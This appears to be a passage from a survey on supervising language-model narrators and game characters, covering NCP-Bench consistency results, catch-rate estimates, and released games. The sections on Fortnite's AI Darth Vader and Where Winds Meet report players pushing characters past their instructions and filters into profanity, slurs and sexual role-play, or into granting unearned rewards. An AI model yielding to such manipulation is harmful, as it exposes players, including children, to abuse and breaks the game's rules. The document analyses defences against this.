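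More sessions would not correct a bias in the simulated player. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks for AI assistants. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly, and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so the assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. A simulated hunter with these traits may kill the wolf early less often than a bored or mischievous person would. The completion rates would then be too high, and the benefit of repair could be too low because the manager would have fewer dead ends to repair.

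The choice of model matters too. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept an assistant the same and changed only the model that played its customer. The assistant's success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on which of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played the customer. A change of that size wouldn't cancel the 28-point gain from repair, but it could easily reorder managers whose scores are close. Commands written by GPT-5 mini may also be easier to interpret when GPT-5 mini is the manager. Clerc and colleagues present the simulations as quick feedback for designers and say the results still need confirmation with human players.

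### When people direct, freedom and structure rise together

Fisher and colleagues had people play the adventurer and the game master in their game about a stolen crown, and asked them how the story felt. The adventurer's quest was to bring the crown back, but whoever activated it inside the palace would become the ruler. The game master decided whether attacks succeeded, could make thefts fail, and chose when the adventurer could act. The partners were anonymous and could communicate only through their actions in the game.

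Each student rated two statements on a five-point scale, at most once a minute during play and again at the end. The first, a measure of structure, was that every action in the story was important and well integrated. The second was "I feel free to make meaningful choices that will influence this story".

Ratings for structure and agency rose and fell together, whereas a trade-off would have paired high ratings for one with low ratings for the other. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relationship, the correlation between the final ratings was 0.858 for game masters and 0.846 for adventurers. The correlations for ratings during play were similar, at 0.825 and 0.835.

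People who enjoy a game may give it high marks for everything, which could explain the correlations. *Structure, Agency, and Intent*, an earlier pilot by Siler and Ware, found correlations of 0.83 and 0.72 across 22 sessions, but its star ratings were so often identical that the researchers suspected some students of clicking the same number twice. The later study used agreement ratings instead of stars and found correlations at least as strong, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out general enjoyment.

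Comparing the two partners avoids this problem because each rating comes from a different person. It is also closer to the narrative paradox, since the game master stands in for the author. The correlation between the game master's rating of structure and the adventurer's rating of agency was only 0.055, which supports neither a trade-off between the two nor a tendency to rise together. But with only 30 usable sessions, the study would probably have missed a modest relationship in either direction.

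The pilot also tested a measure close to the acceptance rate. Siler and Ware counted how often the game master made the player's actions fail, as a share of the times it could have. They expected more interference to go with less agency. The correlation was positive, at 0.44, but not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The player's share of all actions had almost no correlation with agency (0.06).

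Two sessions from the later study show that a player's sense of agency can differ widely from the acceptance rate. In one, the game master allowed the adventurer only one action, a journey from one place to another, but the player reported a positive feeling of agency. In the other, the game master twice took away what the player needed for the quest. The player gave up on the quest, killed every other character, collected every item and became monarch. Most of these actions succeeded, but they no longer served anything the player had wanted to do, and the player gave agency the lowest possible rating.

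Fisher and colleagues found that ratings of agency often dropped after the adventurer was locked up or an action failed, but recovered quickly once the player had another way forward. This suggests judging a manager partly by what it offers after a refusal. ChatRPG's players similarly accepted a refusal when it came with more information or a visible consequence.

There is less evidence from people playing with language-model characters. In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026), 33 people tried a detective game with a language model alone and with a structure that controlled what the suspects could reveal. None of the nine questionnaire items, which included the player's influence, differed significantly between the two versions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a smaller detective study in which ten people gave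 similar first-play ratings to tightly and loosely constrained prompts. Both studies are too small to prove that constraints take nothing away from the player, but if players had felt a loss as large as the drop in acceptance rate from 0.49 to 0.11, it would probably have been noticeable.

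## NCP-Bench: how often a language-model narrator breaks the story

NCP-Bench (for "narrative commitment preservation") measures how long a language model can narrate an interactive story before it contradicts an established fact, breaks a rule of the plot or ignores what the player did. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from the synopses of 100 films for *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* Its narrator writes free prose, and another model has to work out from that prose what has changed, whereas events in the *Little Red Riding Hood* tests took effect as operations that code could check.

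### Facts, commitments and plot steps

For each film, language models drafted a specification, and human experts reviewed and corrected it. Each specification contains a fact ledger, a list of plot steps and a set of commitments, which are authorial goals of three types. The fact ledger serves as a world state but is written in ordinary sentences. It starts with about 17 facts on average, including things that haven't happened yet or that the player's character doesn't know. A typical story has 15 plot steps and 12 commitments.

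| Commitment | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A condition stays true during a stated part of the story | The player remains undercover until exposed |
| Ordering | One event happens before another | The alliance forms before the betrayal |
| Achievement | Something happens by the end | The player obtains the evidence |

A narrator can break an invariant or an ordering commitment with a single sentence. An achievement stays pending until the story fulfills it, and a run succeeds only when the story has fulfilled every achievement.

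### One turn of the audit

In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as both the player and the auditor. As the player, it sees only what a real player would see and is prompted to be suspicious, impatient or mischievous, for example by accusing someone without evidence or trying to skip ahead.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the audit with a hypothetical turn from *Iron Man*. The player is Tony Stark, who hasn't yet been captured. According to the fact ledger, he hasn't started building powered armor. An ordering commitment also requires his captors to put him to work in their workshop before he secretly builds the armor.

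1. The player types, "I activate my Mark I armor and fly away from the desert base."
2. The narrator replies in at most 150 words. Its prompt includes the current facts, the commitments and the current plot step, but in this example it still describes the thrusters igniting and Stark soaring into the night.
3. The auditor lists the facts that this reply would add or cancel.
4. It checks the reply against the fact ledger, the commitments and the player's input. It finds a fact conflict, because the armor doesn't exist, and a commitment conflict, because the workshop scene hasn't happened.
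5. A second prompt reviews these findings and demands stronger evidence. It confirms them, and the run ends.

If the reply had passed, the auditor would have updated the fact ledger, checked whether the plot step was complete and marked any commitments the story had fulfilled. A run without a confirmed conflict continues until it succeeds or reaches 100 turns.

The narrator can block a player's action if it acknowledges the attempt and explains the result. In this scene, Stark could reach for the controls of a suit he has only imagined, and the officers around him could wonder what he is doing.

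### Six narrators

Ma and colleagues ran six models on all 100 stories. The last three columns show the percentage of runs with each kind of conflict, and one reply can cause more than one kind.

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot steps completed | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Player's action ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
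| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its stories were still free of conflicts after 20 turns. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached turn 100 without a conflict.

The models had the relevant facts in their prompts, so simple forgetting can't explain all of these failures. In the *Alien* story, the fact ledger listed Dallas as on the bridge. The narrator placed him in a doorway, said he was not on the bridge, and never explained how he had moved. In *Halloween*, Laurie called out Michael's name before the plot allowed her to know about him. In *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message, but the narrator had him delete it unsent.

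Long survival doesn't mean that the narrator managed the plot well, because a narrator has fewer chances to contradict itself when little happens. GPT-5.2 lasted longest but completed the smallest share of the plot, roughly one step every 22 turns. Even that rate may overstate its progress, because in *Iron Man* every model got credit for at least one of the 13 steps, including those that failed on the second turn. GPT-5.2 survived 73 turns of that story and got credit for only one step.

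One of the researchers also narrated *Iron Man* against a hostile player and completed all 13 steps in 19 turns without a conflict. This shows that a person can do the task, although it was only one story and the narrator had helped design the test.

### Better memory and kinder players

Ma and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system called HiAgent, which condenses earlier parts of the interaction into summaries. Separately, they replaced the hostile player with a cooperative one. They used GPT-5.4-mini to audit 100 runs of each of the three versions.

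| | Hostile player | Hostile player, with HiAgent | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22.2 | 30.1 | 46.1 |
| Runs with a fact conflict | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| Runs with a commitment conflict | 26 | 4 | 9 |
| Runs that ignored the player's action | 13 | 38 | 18 |
| Runs that reached turn 100 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Runs that fulfilled every achievement | 2 | 0 | 0 |

HiAgent nearly eliminated commitment conflicts, but the narrator ignored the player almost three times as often. Ma and colleagues suggest that the summaries lose the details of what the player has just tried to do. A drama manager that used this kind of memory would protect the plot but sacrifice some player agency.

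The narrator failed on about 4.3% of turns with a hostile player and 1.8% with a cooperative one. Even with the cooperative player, 81 of the 100 stories broke.

Models do much better when nobody interrupts them. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had models write complete stories and counted the contradictions. The best model, GPT-5-Reasoning, made 0.113 errors per 10,000 words. At that rate, about one in 30 passages the length of 20 full-length NCP-Bench replies would contain an error. In NCP-Bench, GPT-5.2 failed in 58 of 100 stories over 20 turns. The gap is very large, although the two tests used different models and judges, and NCP-Bench also counts broken commitments and ignored actions.

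### Newer models on an easier test

In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several models newer and stronger than these six, including GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on stories of up to 20 steps. Their consistency score is the percentage of stories still free of contradictions at each step, averaged over the 20 steps. GPT-5.6-sol scored 99.0. If GPT-5.2 failed at a constant rate in NCP-Bench, its result there would correspond to about 65 on this scale.

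Some of that difference is probably real progress, but the newer test is also much easier. Its simulated player chooses from three options that the narrator offers, so it can't announce that it has a flying suit. The test also has no plot commitments to break.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether adding layers helps. Giving each character its own agent raised the score for meaningful story development by 14.6 points over a single narrator, averaged across the newer models, but lowered consistency by 2.7. A planning step that reconciled the characters' proposals before the narrator wrote anything raised development by another 3.4 points and lowered consistency by 5.3. Structured memory made no clear difference to consistency, and its technical failures often ended runs early. None of these layers checked the finished text and rejected contradictions, so the results aren't evidence against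 a supervisor that does.

Short tests can also be misleading. Of the first contradictions that the newer models produced within 20 steps, 56% came after step 10.

### The catch rate a supervisor needs

NCP-Bench makes it possible to estimate how good a supervisor would have to be. Suppose that GPT-5.2 fails with the same probability r on every turn. If 42% of stories survive 20 turns, then:

(1 − r)^20 = 0.42, so r = 4.2%

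Now suppose an author wants 95% of stories to survive 20 turns. The failure rate that reaches the player, q, then has to satisfy:

(1 − q)^20 = 0.95, so q = 0.26%

The supervisor must therefore catch and repair about 94% of the narrator's failures (1 − 0.26/4.2). Over 100 turns, q has to be 0.051%, so the supervisor must catch and repair about 99% of them.

| Narrator and player | Failures per turn | Catch rate for 95% survival over 20 turns | Over 100 turns |
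|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, hostile player | 4.2% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini, cooperative player | 1.8% | 85% | 97% |

With 100 stories, the margin of error on 42% survival is about ten percentage points either way, so the first catch rate could be anywhere from 92% to 95%.

The constant failure rate is also only an assumption. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that it fit AI agents' results on software and research tasks reasonably well. A constant rate of 4.2% per turn would give GPT-5.2 a half-life of 16 turns as a narrator and an average story length of about 23 turns. Its stories actually lasted 33 turns on average, so the failure rate among the surviving stories must have fallen over time.

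The reason may be that the narrator becomes more reliable as a story goes on, or that some stories are easier than others, so mostly easy ones remain after 20 turns. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a single curve of success against task length can't generally separate these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. Ma and colleagues ran each model only once per story in the main experiment.

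If the failure rate falls within every story, a supervisor would need to catch a slightly smaller share of failures over 100 turns. Only 21 runs reached turn 100, and five of those were GPT-4o-mini's, so at most 16 of GPT-5.2's stories can have got that far. Even if all 16 did, the supervisor would need to catch about 97% of failures.

If stories differ in difficulty, the average doesn't show how often the hardest ones fail. Suppose that GPT-5.2 fails on 1% of turns in 40% of stories and on 8.9% of turns in the rest. Then 42% of stories would also survive 20 turns. A supervisor that catches 94% of failures would keep about 99% of the easy stories intact over those turns, but only 90% of the hard ones.

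### How much an auditor misses

A language model can now be very good at finding contradictions that researchers have planted. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) reported in *Finding Flawed Fictions* that almost all the models they tested performed close to chance at deciding whether a story of 1,200 to 4,000 words contained a plot hole. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all 120 planted contradictions, even when the two conflicting statements were about 101,000 words apart.

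Contradictions that a narrator produces by itself may be harder to spot. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares an automatic judge with human readers on 36 generated stories. The judge found four of the five errors that the readers confirmed, and raised four false alarms. Five errors are far too few for a reliable estimate, but if a supervisor caught 80% of GPT-5.2's failures and repaired every one it caught, 84% of stories would survive 20 turns and 43% would survive 100, assuming a constant failure rate. In a larger sample of 120 stories, Chen and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three model judges matched human labels for 86%.

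For NCP-Bench, human experts reviewed 100 final results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed four, all borderline fact conflicts. Those runs contained well over 2,000 replies, so false alarms affected only about 0.2% of replies. A game could easily tolerate that many unnecessary rewrites. However, reviewing final results is a much weaker check for conflicts the auditor missed on earlier turns, and those misses determine the catch rate.

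The comparison of auditors suggests that they miss some conflicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the narrator, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 reported fact conflicts in 60%, 64% and 67% of runs, and commitment conflicts in 26%, 32% and 41%. The first two each found no conflicts in five runs, while GPT-5.2 found at least one in every run. GPT-5.2 may have caught real errors that the others missed, or it may have been too strict. The auditors' overall results were closely correlated, but they could still have flagged different replies. If Gemini missed conflicts in the main experiment, GPT-5.2's true failure rate as a narrator is higher than 4.2%.

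### Stopping a story and saving it

When NCP-Bench's auditor finds a conflict, it ends the story, whereas a supervisor would go on to repair it. The 42% is therefore a result for an unsupervised narrator. No version of the test lets the narrator try again after a conflict.

The audit checks each reply before adding it to the transcript, so a game could block a bad line at that point and ask for another. Only the fact extraction and the conflict check would have to finish before the player saw the text. The program could update the plot steps and commitments while the player was reading.

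Repairs would sometimes fail too. If a supervisor catches 97% of bad replies and successfully rewrites 97% of those, it fixes only 94% overall, just enough for 20 turns with GPT-5.2. It also has to check each rewritten line, which may contain a new contradiction. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes a general loop in which an imperfect checker examines each draft several times and the program uses the votes to decide whether to accept or repair it. Three independent checks that each caught 80% of errors would together catch 99%, if failing any one check triggered a repair. In practice they would catch fewer, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

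Another approach lets the narrator propose changes to the world but not make them. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) attributes much of the drift in language-model games to narrators that can assert any change in prose. Its system instead stores the world as structured records and validates changes before writing them. Code could then reject an impossible action such as Stark's flight, as in the *Little Red Riding Hood* tests, but the game would still have to check the narrator's prose.

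Players of a real game might also tolerate many of the errors that end an NCP-Bench run. In one *Indiana Jones* story, an inflated raft later appeared deflated without explanation. The audit counts this the same as revealing a villain's identity too early, but *Façade*'s players often overlooked or explained away much stranger behavior. Suppose only one in four of GPT-5.2's failures did real damage. For 95% of stories to survive 20 turns, a supervisor would need to catch 76% of the damaging failures. For 95% to survive 100 turns, it would need to catch 95% of them. The true fraction of damaging failures can't be determined from the published results, because Ma and colleagues did not rate the conflicts by severity or ask players which ones they noticed.

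## Fortnite's Darth Vader and other characters in released games

Epic Games put a language-model Darth Vader into the online shooter *Fortnite* on May 16, 2025, and he was swearing at players that same day. NCP-Bench counts broken facts and broken plots, but no plot check would have stopped those lines.

Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) introduced Darth Vader as a boss in Fortnite's Battle Royale mode. The first player to recruit Vader added him to their team, and each teammate could then press a button to talk to him about the Force, the Galactic Empire or tactics for the end of the match. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024. Jones's estate had agreed to the use of his voice.

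*Emerging Practices in LLM-integrated Game Writing* (Sezen and Sezen, 2025) describes Vader's role as relatively static and designed for repeated interactions. A drama manager would have had little to do, because there was no story to protect and Vader knew no secret that had to come out at the right moment. Epic's controls covered what he might say and who could talk to him.

Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes those controls. Epic said it had written system instructions (standing orders in the model's prompt) and added filters against harmful replies. Someone who looked through the game's code found bans on sexual and romantic language, politics, negative body image and several other subjects. The feature stayed off for children until a parent or guardian consented.

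If a player kept trying to make Vader break his instructions, Vader would eventually leave the squad, and the player could not recruit him again in that session. Grace and Trip throw out an abusive guest in much the same way. In both games, the penalty is something the character might plausibly do.

### What players got Vader to say

One player swore at Vader, and he swore back. Epic announced a hotfix, a quick patch to the running game, at 11:19 a.m. Eastern time on launch day, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*. Epic said the hotfix had taken less than 30 minutes and that the swearing "shouldn't happen again", according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*.

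In another clip, Vader appeared to say an anti-gay slur. Epic attributed this to the player's prompt and announced a fix for it too. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes other clips in which he made offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people and talked about pornography.

Thirty minutes is a fast response, but players had already heard, recorded and shared the lines Epic was fixing. Epic also didn't say in its statements whether it changed Vader's instructions, the filters or both. This matters because an instruction, like IBSEN's directives, only makes a bad line less likely, whereas a filter can stop the line if it detects the problem.

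The clips don't show how often Vader misbehaved, because many people were deliberately testing him. To take invented figures, if he gave ten million replies in a day and one in 100,000 was unacceptable, players would have had 100 bad replies to clip, even though 99.999% were fine. Such rare faults make a released character harder to supervise than one in a study. NCP-Bench's main experiment had only 600 runs, so a fault this rare would probably never have appeared in it.

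Some players also enjoy testing a character's limits. Sezen and Sezen mention that several reviewers of a detective demo from the company Inworld enjoyed finding unexpected replies, including ones that broke the story. A studio therefore can't assume that a player who pushes a character off course is unhappy or hostile.

In *Façade*, nobody could coax a slur out of Trip, because no actor had recorded one.

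### The actors' union objects

The following Monday, the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic, Newsday reported. The union complained that Llama had replaced human work, including that of actors who had imitated Vader in earlier games, without giving notice or bargaining over terms. It did not object to recreating Jones's voice, and welcomed such replicas when the performer or the estate controls them.

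The union reportedly withdrew the charge by the end of July 2025, a few weeks after its members ratified a new agreement with game companies. The evidence for the withdrawal is thin. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* relies on posts on X and notes that neither side had made an official statement.

Epic took a different approach to voices the next year. In *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026), it announced voices for 36 *Fortnite* characters, made from recordings by independent professional actors who had agreed to that use. It planned to approach the unions and the characters' previous actors next.

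### Epic's tools for other developers

Those voices belong to a feature called conversations, which lets outside developers build characters like Vader. Epic Games' *State of Unreal 2025 Highlights for Fortnite Creators* (2025) had promised to share the technology behind him. Developers could experiment with the feature from April 2026 and, from July 30, publish the results on "islands", which are separate games inside *Fortnite*.

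A developer describes a character in a prompt, as in the tavern example. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* recommends short, specific descriptions, some repetition of essential facts, and sample lines of dialogue. If a restaurant cashier starts talking about working in the kitchen, the developer can add that the cashier only works the register and name the person who cooks.

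The tools also contain most of what a developer needs to build a drama manager. Code can add or remove prompts while the game runs. A developer could use this to withhold the ledger's location from Mara, as in the earlier examples.

Code can also act on what the character concludes. Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains that the model fills in fields the developer has defined. In one example, the fields record how many times the character has interacted with the player, how the character feels about the current interaction, and how those feelings have changed. Orchid-Creator gives a similar job to a second model. Here the model that plays the character also fills in the fields, so if a player wins the character over with flattery, the flattery affects the record too.

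Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a player who wants to enter a tournament. The player may have to reach a certain level and convince a character that they are worthy before the game opens the city gates. If code checks the level, a beginner can't get in even by convincing the character. But if the developer only tells the character to admit experienced players, a beginner can try to talk their way past both conditions.

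Epic Games controls the content filters. It adds safety layers to every character, and its *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) forbid developers to design a character that gets around them. The rules also ban characters that give medical or mental health guidance or act as a romantic partner. Epic's *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) dates these rules to April 16, the day the experimental version appeared. Every character must also suit its island's age rating, and developers can't edit 17 of Epic's own characters.

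Epic does not publish how often the safety layers fail, and one of its privacy choices makes the failure rate harder to measure. According to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, the company stores no transcripts unless a player reports the character, in which case it receives a text log of the conversation. This protects players, many of whom are young, but it means that Epic learns about failures in live play mainly from player reports.

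### Where Winds Meet and the unearned reward

*Where Winds Meet*, a martial arts role-playing game set in tenth-century China, has far more story than Vader's matches. The Chinese company NetEase publishes it, and GamesBeat's *NetEase's Where Winds Meet tops 100M players worldwide* reported its 100 millionth player in August 2026. Writers scripted most of the dialogue, but the guide site All Things How explains that some characters are labeled as AI and open a chat window where the player can type anything. Players can also speak to them through a microphone.

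Players of *Where Winds Meet* soon found that they could skip a side quest's task and talk some of the game's AI characters into giving them the reward. GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* describes the trick as a loophole that spread quickly on Reddit.

This is the same error as the false YES in Drama Llama, but here players were trying to cause it. The game apparently used a conversation to determine whether the player had earned something, although the developers could have used code to check whether the task was done.

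Other players invented whole plots. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* describes a player who convinced a male character that the player's character was pregnant with his child. In All Things How's version, the character is a guard, and the story continues until the baby dies off screen and he breaks down in grief. Kotaku describes a character that went along with sexual role-play and treated a player's typed sound effects as real events.

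In each case, the character accepted the player's account of events. ChatRPG's Examiner would have checked the claim against the story before the character replied. Even a simple world state would have helped, because a character whose prompt lists its relationships and recent events has some reason to doubt a stranger who mentions a child.

Some of these scenes did little harm to the game. The guard's grief doesn't affect the main plot, and the player presumably enjoyed causing it. But PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* reports that relationships between players and characters depend on the chat feature, so some of these conversations have consequences in the game.

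NetEase and its studio, Everstone, do not appear to have said publicly what checks the characters' replies. The reports show only that any checks in place at launch did not stop these conversations.

### Teammates that plan

The characters in two other shooters act as well as talk. Krafton's PUBG Ally is a teammate that players can talk with during a match and that can coordinate and fight beside them. Hyunseung Kim of Krafton presented it at the AI and Games Conference in the talk *From NPCs to Teammates* (November 2026). The talk's summary mentions training, evaluation with real players and lessons from live use, but no checks on what Ally may say or do.

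Qualcomm's MindSand Behavior Engine has a clearer division of labor. Murali Mantravadi of Qualcomm described it the next day at the same AI and Games Conference, in *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026), using the cooperative game *Starship Troopers: Extermination* as the example. It works roughly like this:

1. The player gives the squad an order by voice.
2. The engine condenses the state of the game, what the teammates can perceive and their personalities into a short text.
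3. The language model interprets the order and writes a plan for the squad, with both dialogue and actions.
4. The game's existing code carries out the actions, including all the movement.

If the player shouts, "Hold the east wall!", the model may assign two troopers to the wall and a third to fetch ammunition, but the game's own code moves them. If the wall has collapsed and no route leads there, the pathfinding code can't send the troopers to it. Physical actions therefore stay within what the game already allows.

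But this kind of code only checks whether an action is possible, not whether it is sensible. If the model misunderstands the order and sends the whole squad away from the base, the code won't stop them. The precondition checks in the *Little Red Riding Hood* tests had the same limitation. The code also doesn't check dialogue, so a trooper could announce "Wall secure!" while standing somewhere else.

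The summary doesn't mention a filter for that dialogue, or state whether players of the released game can already use the system.

| Character | What the model decides | Checks that the company describes | What remains undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader | What he says | Instructions, filters, parental consent, leaving the squad | How often the filters failed |
| Characters on *Fortnite* islands | What they say, and fields that can trigger events | Safety layers, rules for developers, parental control, player reports | How often the safety layers fail |
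| Chat characters in *Where Winds Meet* | What they say and, it seems, some quest outcomes | None found | The whole arrangement |
| PUBG Ally | Not specified | None in the talk's summary | Limits on speech and actions |
| *Starship Troopers* squad | What they say and the squad's plan | The game's own code carries out the actions | Any check on dialogue; whether it has been released |

The companies may well use checks they don't describe, since publishing the details of a filter helps people who want to get past it. But only the *Fortnite* entries describe a layer that reads or restricts the characters' words, and its purpose is to keep those words acceptable.

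### A line can serve the plot and still be unacceptable

A story supervisor checks whether a line serves the plot, while a content filter checks whether it is acceptable to the person who hears it, who may be a child. If Mara names the mill in her first sentence, she ruins the plot without saying anything offensive. An auditor like NCP-Bench's would reject that line, but it would accept one in which she reveals the mill at the right moment while swearing. A profanity filter would accept the first line and reject the second.

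Content rules sometimes forbid lines that are fine as drama. *Fortnite*'s rules ban any reference to alcohol, so on a *Fortnite* island Mara couldn't pour the player a beer, and her tavern would have to become something else, such as a teahouse.

A company may want a third kind of check, on behalf of its business partners. Game File describes a clip in which Vader and an unimpressed player discussed an officially licensed Jeep that stood nearby. Vader said he saw little purpose in it, since the Force was a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler. The line suits the character and is safe for a child, but the carmaker might not have liked it.

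With villains, the needs of the story conflict directly with the filter. Suppose the thief corners the player in the tavern, and the author wants this to frighten the player into running to the mill. The thief has to make a convincing threat. *Fortnite*'s rules forbid threatening and intimidating content, but the ban appears under a heading on bullying and seems to be mainly about how people treat one another. The rules on age ratings are more useful here. They allow scary content that isn't "intense or sustained" and mild profanity that isn't frequent.

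A filter that reads one line at a time can't apply those last two rules, because whether menace is sustained depends on earlier lines. It needs a record, such as the number of threats in the last ten minutes. A drama manager already keeps such records, and it could plan around the limit by keeping the thief polite in the early scenes and saving his threats for the climax. A filter working alone would let him use up the permitted threats in casual conversation, then block the ones he made at the climax.

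The two components also have to run in the right order. Suppose the thief says, "Your friend is tied up at the mill, and I'll enjoy what comes next." The supervisor records that the player knows where the friend is, but the filter then blocks the line as too cruel, and the player hears something bland instead. The world state is now wrong, and the game may move on to a rescue the player knows nothing about. To prevent this, the program should update the world state only from the words that reach the player, and send any replacement line back through the story check.

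When the filter conflicts with what the scene calls for, the filter usually has to take precedence. If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, Epic has its characters direct the player to professional help, whatever role the characters are playing, and this is justified even if it spoils the scene.

### California's condition for game characters

In 2025, the California Legislature passed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services.

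Vader, who chats between gunfights, might not meet SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, in which case he wouldn't need an exemption. Characters on *Fortnite* islands forget everything after each round, which makes a lasting relationship less likely. But forgetting may not exclude them from the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that SB 243, unlike a similar New York law, doesn't mention whether a chatbot retains a user's history. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims adds that a chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether it is a companion, so a character written as a shopkeeper could count if players can form a relationship with her.

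For characters that do meet the definition, the law has an exclusion. It covers a bot that is a feature of a video game, provided that all of the following are true:

- It gives only replies related to the game.
- It cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- It cannot maintain a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the game.

Legislators added the exclusion by amendment. A California Legislature analysis lists it among several changes that led some supporters to abandon the bill, such as replacing outside audits with self-reporting.

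SB 243's exclusion applies only if the character stays on topic. Going off topic is just a writing flaw in most games, but under this law it can require the studio to meet the duties of a companion chatbot's operator.

The word "cannot" sets a standard that is hard for a language model to meet. If a studio merely instructs Mara to avoid a subject, she will probably avoid it, but a persistent player may still get her to discuss it. Read strictly, the exclusion requires a guarantee, which a prompt can't provide, though a court might accept reasonable safeguards instead. The phrase "maintain a dialogue" also suggests that one stray remark about the weather wouldn't matter, but the ban on discussing self-harm has no such allowance.

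On this reading, the exclusion would not cover the characters who joined in sexual role-play in *Where Winds Meet*, unless the developers have since restricted them. Vader's opinion of the Jeep is probably safe because the Jeep was in the game.

Epic's response to self-harm is a harder case. Telling a player where to get help is the kind of thing the law requires of companion chatbots, but a character who does it has arguably discussed self-harm. A studio could reduce the risk by having code end the conversation and display a fixed referral outside the story, so that no model has to word it.

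A game can also lose the exclusion even when its characters stay on topic. In the Dramamancer example, Pyungsoo comforts a girl whose dog has died. His lines serve the plot and suit a young audience, but a conversation about grief may well be "related to mental health". The developer of a game on such a subject would be wise to plan for the notice and the crisis protocol from the start.

The law's wording may change. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* analyzes a 2026 bill that proposed amendments on sexually explicit conduct and minors. A studio that relies on the exclusion should check the current text as well as the 2025 act.
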